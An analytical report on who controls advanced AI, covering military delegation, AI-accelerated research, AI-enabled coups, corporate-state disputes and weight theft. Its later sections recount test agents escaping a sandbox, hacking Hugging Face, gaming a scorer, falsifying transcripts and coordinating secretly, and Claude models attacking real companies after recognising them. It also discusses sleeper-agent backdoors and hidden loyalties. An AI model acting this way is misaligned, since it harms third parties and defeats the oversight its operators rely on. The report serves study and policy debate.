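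Two of the seven lead projects illustrate the difference between executing orders and choosing aims. Swarm Forge looks for new ways of fighting with AI, which mostly concerns execution. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Planning a campaign involves choosing intermediate aims, such as which city to take first and what losses to accept, so Agent Network could shift more authority to machines than a faster drone would. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, published by the US National Defense University, also describes the department's AI push as a change in who holds decision-making authority. Each project does have one accountable human leader, and the strategy does not tell anyone to let machines decide on war. But the strategy is a clear example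 of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because Hegseth openly accepts less reliable control in return for speed.

American policy on autonomous weapons leaves room for this. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must give some autonomous weapons an additional review, but the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person in the loop. Senior officers often say they want a person in the loop, but Scharre notes that this isn't official policy. Hegseth doesn't mention the directive in the memo, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. Because the directive is a departmental rule rather than a statute, the new board might be able to waive parts of it.

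### What recent wars show

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Arbel and Tokson see this as an early sign that races push people to delegate too much. Such drones were still a minority in late 2025, when Scharre described the tens of thousands of drones at the front as mostly remote-controlled and barely coordinated with one another.

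Reports from the war in Gaza give a more serious reason to doubt that human approval ensures human judgement. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they approved the strikes but exercised less judgement than a ship's crew that only supervises a weapon in automatic mode, because the crew at least decides when the danger justifies switching that mode on.

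Arbel and Tokson also question how strong the pressure to delegate has to be. AI knowledge spreads quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model capable of step-by-step reasoning only four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model, so a country that spends a few extra months testing its systems may lose little. This is a good argument for caution in procurement and planning, but it is weaker for missile attacks, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. Armed forces could reasonably automate their close defences and still take their time over campaign plans, but Hegseth's strategy demands speed in both.

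### AI research at AI companies

Some entrepreneurs want AI to run most of a business. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes Swan AI, an Israeli start-up whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual revenue without hiring anyone else, with more than 20 AI agents doing the work. The paper compares such a firm to a self-driving car whose owner still chooses the destination. The comparison supports Davidson, because the owners keep the profits and choose the aims. It fits less well once many such firms compete at machine speed, because an owner who is slow to change the firm's aims may lose to one who lets AI choose them.

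AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than other organisations have. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code. The share of research done by AI is harder to measure, because an experiment involves choosing a question, running the test and interpreting the result, and AI may do only one of these.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out the main limits of the estimate. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the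 analysis included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that is about 40% of Anthropic's current progress, in addition to whatever AI was already contributing before the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. These redactions, a result of competition, make it harder for the public to tell how much of the research is still directed by people.

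Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company had trouble telling whether it had crossed it. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document was less certain and said an overall factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models.

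The company had full access to its own data, a numerical threshold to compare them with and an outside evaluator on site, yet it took months to decide which side of the threshold it was on. A ministry with no agreed measure of its dependence on AI would probably find the question much harder. However, people did notice the change, argue about it and announce a conclusion, which is roughly what Davidson expects.

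Faster progress isn't evidence of who chooses the direction of the research. Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. A researcher can test whether a new training method raises a model's score, but deciding whether the method was worth studying and what to try next often takes judgement.

METR's estimate is therefore consistent with AI doing much of the execution in AI research while people still supply most of the judgement about what to research next. The estimate covers only one company, and it can't show whether people there do supply most of that judgement.

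People could also lose influence over which results the company accepts. If a company produces results twice as fast with the same number of researchers, they have half as much time to check each one, and the company will be tempted to let AI do the checking. If that AI rated work like its own more highly, the company could gradually lose better human ideas without any person deciding to reject them.

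### How to tell when people have lost the decisions

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. These figures would show where AI is spreading. To find out whether the people who sign off on decisions still control them, an organisation could measure how often they overrule the AI, how long they take to decide, and how well they manage without it.

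The rate at which people overrule an AI adviser is easy to record but hard to interpret. Let $w$ be the share of its advice that is wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that people catch, and $f$ the share of good advice that they mistakenly reject. They overrule it at a rate of

$$wc + (1-w)f.$$

If 5% of the advice is wrong, and people catch 80% of the errors and reject 1% of the good advice, they reject about 5% of all the advice. If the adviser improves until only 1% of its advice is wrong, that rate falls to about 1.8%. But if the adviser stays the same and people grow careless, catching only 10% of its errors, the rate falls to about 1.5%. A minister who saw only the records could hardly tell whether the adviser had improved or the department had become careless.

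Planting errors would distinguish between the two. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice. A ministry could similarly slip deliberately bad recommendations into its officials' work, count how many they caught and block the rest before they took effect. This would measure $c$ directly. It works only for mistakes that the testers can think of, so it would reveal inattention better than subtle bias in the advice.

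Review time gives an earlier warning. Ten officers who each work eight hours have a total of 4,800 minutes a day. If they receive 480 proposals, they have ten minutes for each; if they receive 4,800, they have one. If an independent check takes at least five minutes, they cannot check all 4,800, whatever their procedures require. The organisation can calculate this before it buys the system. After installation, it can compare the time officers spend on sound proposals with the time they spend on proposals that turn out to be wrong. If the times are the same, the officers are not noticing which proposals are wrong.

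The last measure is how well people do the work when the AI is unavailable. Some early evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but a similar decline would matter far more in a department that might need to switch its AI off.

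Governments can test in advance whether their officials could still make decisions without AI. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly in case GPS failed. A finance ministry could draft part of each budget without its AI system, and an army could run some of its planning exercises the same way. Under Hegseth's strategy, exercises run without AI risk losing their funding.

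## Which people command the leading systems

If people keep control of the most capable AI systems, it still matters which people. A country's AI might be controlled by its government as a whole, by its president alone, or by a chief executive and a few trusted engineers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country by weakening the main obstacle, which is that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them.

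South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, met that obstacle when he declared martial law in December 2024. Soldiers went to the National Assembly on his orders but did not stop 190 members from voting to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not done so, though Yoon disputed this.

### Three routes to a coup

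The first route is to replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse, warn a judge or work slowly, whereas an AI system built to obey will carry it out. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 50 do so is about 8%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 77%.

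Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, explains them as coordination games in which officers try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. A plotter who looks likely to win can therefore sway a whole army, so having many officers protects a country less than the calculation suggests, since it treats their decisions as independent. Copies of one AI model protect a country even less, because fifty copies will probably all refuse or all comply, and whoever trains the model has a large influence on which they do.

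The second route is hidden loyalty. An insider at an AI company could train a model to behave normally for customers while secretly serving one person. If ministries and armed forces then adopted the model, that person would have agents throughout the state. AI systems help build their successors, so the loyalty could pass to later models.

Experiments show that parts of this are possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a fourth that could only question the model did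 not. The teams knew there was something to look for, and a careful plotter would have hidden the aim better.

The third route, which needs no secret training, is for a few people to have sole use of systems that far surpass everyone else's at planning, cyberattack or weapons design. Company leaders might do this first, since they decide how to use their companies' computing power, but a head of government could do it by taking over a national AI project. This is the "snap coup" that Amadori and colleagues describe, except that Davidson and colleagues don't think it requires full superintelligence.

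### How plausible a coup is

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and his co-authors, recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. But a developer can also train a version that doesn't refuse, and AI companies already keep such versions for research, so refusals restrain a company's customers better than they restrain its leaders. The paper therefore also recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, recording what insiders ask them to do, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities.

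AI companies have no troops, which makes a coup by a chief executive rather unlikely in the near term. Their lack of troops is less reassuring about a president, who already commands the army and the police and may only need to remove officials' ability to obstruct him.

Anyone plotting a coup with AI also has to trust the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter must give the AI great power and can't easily have other people monitor it. If the AI seized a country and then gave it to the plotter, that would be good evidence that alignment worked. The risk that the AI would keep power ought to deter a cautious plotter, although people who attempt coups already accept a fair chance of prison or death.

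### Companies as powers in their own right

A small group might use a large technology company as well as a government. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors, with a kind of sovereignty over a digital space that states can't fully reach. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of a sitting president without asking any court or agency. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed that AI companies take part when governments negotiate rules for AI.

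In *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, the international relations scholar Stephen Walt replied to the first essay by arguing that states would remain stronger than companies, because they control the territory where companies operate and can tax, regulate or break them up. Both essays can be right, since a company can be a party to the competition without being as powerful as a state. The practical questions are how much a state can make a company do and how much it knows about the company's AI systems.

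AI companies hold the weights of their own models and decide who may use them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

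Reserving the best models for internal use might prevent some misuse, but it also resembles the third route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The few people able to direct the strongest systems would all work for the company or have its permission. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees nonetheless feared that executives would put profit first.

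### What staff can do

Employees have the same kind of leverage that soldiers have in a coup. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The threat worked because nobody else could do their jobs, and he was back in under a week. The employees used their leverage to reinstate him, so staff power doesn't always restrain the person at the top.

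In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had the leverage over its staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

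Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the fullest account of both sides. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three safety researchers it fired, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but it did not disclose what the violations were. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

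The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and feared the company might use the affair to justify giving outside auditors less access.

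Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI controls whether the details that would settle it are published. Its secrets are valuable enough that it has to enforce its rules on information, including for safety staff. But the same rules give its leaders a lawful reason to remove the people who know most about whether its models are under control. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. If AI takes over more of the research, OpenAI will also lose less by dismissing the next employee who objects.

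### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can see things the public can't, and their careers don't depend entirely on one company. Both companies now give them access, on somewhat different terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

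A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. So the three former employees' worst fear, that OpenAI would end its work with METR, had not come true by November. Their milder fear, of narrower access, is harder to judge without knowing the scope of each agreement.

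Anthropic's terms seem to allow a deeper review, since a problem may lie outside any scope the parties agreed beforehand. OpenAI's seem to offer more variety, because four organisations with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem. Redaction limits both arrangements, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and its supervisor can order it to fix a serious problem, while AI evaluators work at the companies' invitation and have no such legal power. Their resources are growing, however. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to fund investigations of AI incidents. In July it set out what access outsiders might need to explain why an AI agent had violated people's intentions.

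### What governments can order

The European Union has the strongest specific powers in force over general-purpose models, though the leading companies are American. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

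The Commission has begun to use its position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU could keep a dangerous product out of Europe but would have much less say over what a Californian laboratory does before it has a product.

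American officials are closer to the leading systems but have fewer rules made for them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

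| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

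The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into a company, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace of 2026, companies could develop several generations of models in that time. A requirement for approval before release would not, on its own, cover models that a company never releases, which are the ones that worry the employees who spoke to Mills.

California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law gives employees a lawful way to warn the state about a serious danger, but it doesn't let the state decide what a company trains.

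China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover a model before release, which the American approval requirement would not do by itself. They would also strengthen the state's control over its companies. They might therefore reduce the risk from a runaway system or a reckless company, but not the risk from a leadership that wanted AI staff loyal to itself.

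### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its Claude models. According to the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans". These prohibitions conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered into AI contracts in January.

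Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

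Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not use other powers to punish the supplier for refusing.

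On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

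On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the second designation stands.

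Each side has a serious point about control. If a supplier's restrictions can stop a system during a battle, the supplier shares command of that system, and no army would accept this lightly. But terms allowing "any lawful use" leave the executive to judge what is lawful, at least until a court intervenes. They also take away the supplier's ability to refuse to take part in a power grab, and few other outside bodies could refuse.

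The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained records of close military ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, so the Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to. Even so, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that a fast-tracked move would finish nearly seven months after the order, though litigation may explain some of that time. Anthropic and the government both acted as parties, able to hurt each other but not to command each other. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the government did not get Claude on its own terms.

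### How control leaks

All of this assumes that nobody steals the models' weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. A thief could run the stolen model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests.

AI companies have had several security scares, but none is known to have involved the theft of a leading model. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12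 hours. Anthropic replied that the intrusion was limited and exposed no weights or source code, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026).

Attackers can also try to reach the leading systems through evaluators. The evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The closer an evaluator's access comes to an employee's, the more a spy would gain by compromising the evaluator. This risk is a reason to spend money on evaluators' security, but it also gives companies a plausible excuse for denying evaluators access.

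Some developers give away their models' weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by early December the model led other open-weight models on one independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Now that the weights are public, Moonshot can't recall the model or see what people do with it.

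The best open-weight models trail the best public models by some months, and companies' unreleased models are further ahead. If the first gap is six months and the second is three, somebody who relies on open weights is nine months behind the people inside the leading company. If progress has doubled in speed, those nine months contain as much progress as 18 did before. Secrecy therefore strengthens the few people with access to the newest models, and faster progress strengthens them further even if the gap in months stays the same.

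If a model's weights leak and thousands of organisations can run it, nobody has exclusive power over it. That gives some protection against a coup, but it also means nobody can stop every copy. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing access among several independent bodies to try to avoid both dangers. The group must be small and secure enough to keep the weights safe, but large enough that no one member could take over the rest.

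### Who holds which part of control

The table applies the three parts of control to a leading model at an American company in December 2026.

| Actor | Setting its aims | Knowing what it does | Correcting or stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Choose what to train and approve the model's rules, though training is imprecise | Can see any internal record, but depend on staff and AI monitors to interpret it | Can shut down copies on machines the company controls |
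| Company staff | Turn the leaders' choices into training | Often know most, each about a small part | Can object, resign or warn the authorities, and leaders can dismiss them |
| Home government | Can set terms as a customer, which the company may refuse | Knows mainly what companies and evaluators disclose | Can stop buying; has no licensing law for frontier models, though it has broad emergency powers |
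| Foreign regulators, chiefly the EU | Can make market access depend on safety duties | Can demand information and evaluate models | Can restrict a model in Europe, but can't switch it off in the United States |
| Users | Set tasks within the company's rules | See the output and some of the actions | Can end their own tasks and disconnect their accounts |

Someone who obtained a leading system's weights and enough chips could control their copy in most of the ways the company's leaders can, but would probably have fewer people able to tell them what it was doing.

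## Whether current systems act on aims nobody gave them

Only people and organisations have any control over leading models today. An AI system could join them if it acted on aims nobody gave it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. These break-ins give some evidence on whether AI systems have begun to act on such aims.

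An AI system can break a rule while still pursuing the aim it was given. An accountant who forges a missing receipt to close the books on time is doing her assigned job by forbidden means, whereas one who moves money into his own account has an aim of his own. Corner-cutting like hers can do serious harm, but owners of AI systems can hope to stop it with clearer instructions and closer supervision. A system with its own aims would have a reason to get round both.

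### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", secret text that proves success. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its products to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

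OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside its own network. Investigators found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the next day.

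Earlier signs had appeared during training in May, when agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in shared software. Later that month, an internal team noticed the notes and forbidden use of the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the shared software. They repaired it and tests resumed on 7 July, though the leaders responsible for security incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. Agents were using the internet again within about a day.

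OpenAI explains the intrusion mainly as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Impossible tasks and the research model's persistence made it worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received its reward.

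### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

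OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated and roughly 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them a universal cheat. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

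OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both would be ways to pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the exact figures are uncertain.

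The transcripts show that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, although *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had suggested in July that they might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". At least 96 agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, mostly as small tests of a way to fool the scorer, though they rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

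The agents showed some restraint. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command to the company's cloud systems used a setting that only simulates the result. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

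Most puzzlingly, agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Some left behind scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to finish early as an experiment, after others urged it to. It had seen its flag by cheating and expected to fail anyway, so it reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero". It therefore had little to lose, but its assigned task gave it no reason to help the others. OpenAI thinks the cooperation spread from training in which agents work together through an official tool.

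The inquiry can't settle whether the agents had aims of their own. Its agreed scope left out whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

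### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, grouped into three incidents, Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The European Commission's inquiries followed these disclosures and OpenAI's.

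OpenAI's agents had breached their environment, but the Claude models didn't need to. Anthropic's prompts told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, while a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open. A model in that position had some reason to think that a real website was part of the exercise. The three models in the original disclosure reacted differently to signs that it wasn't:

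- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early on it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.
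- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

In July Anthropic considered all this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged by the newest model's decision to stop. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

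Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a readiness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the badly controlled tests and describes the system as following instructions under a false premise. That explains how the models reached real targets, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising one.

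### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. But the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and a real intrusion was possible only if a connection was open and the exercise led the model to use it. If only 60 runs met both conditions, for example, the rate among them would be one in ten. Four of the six intrusions also came from repeats of a single exercise, so they aren't independent. All the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the runs were unlike general use.

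The figure depends heavily on what is counted. In a wider search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and knew of seven bad runs in total, or one in about 69 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold even though the number of known intrusions had risen.

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time. These rates don't describe general use either, but they suggest that the behaviour was not a rare accident for a model in that position.

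### What other tests have measured

In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

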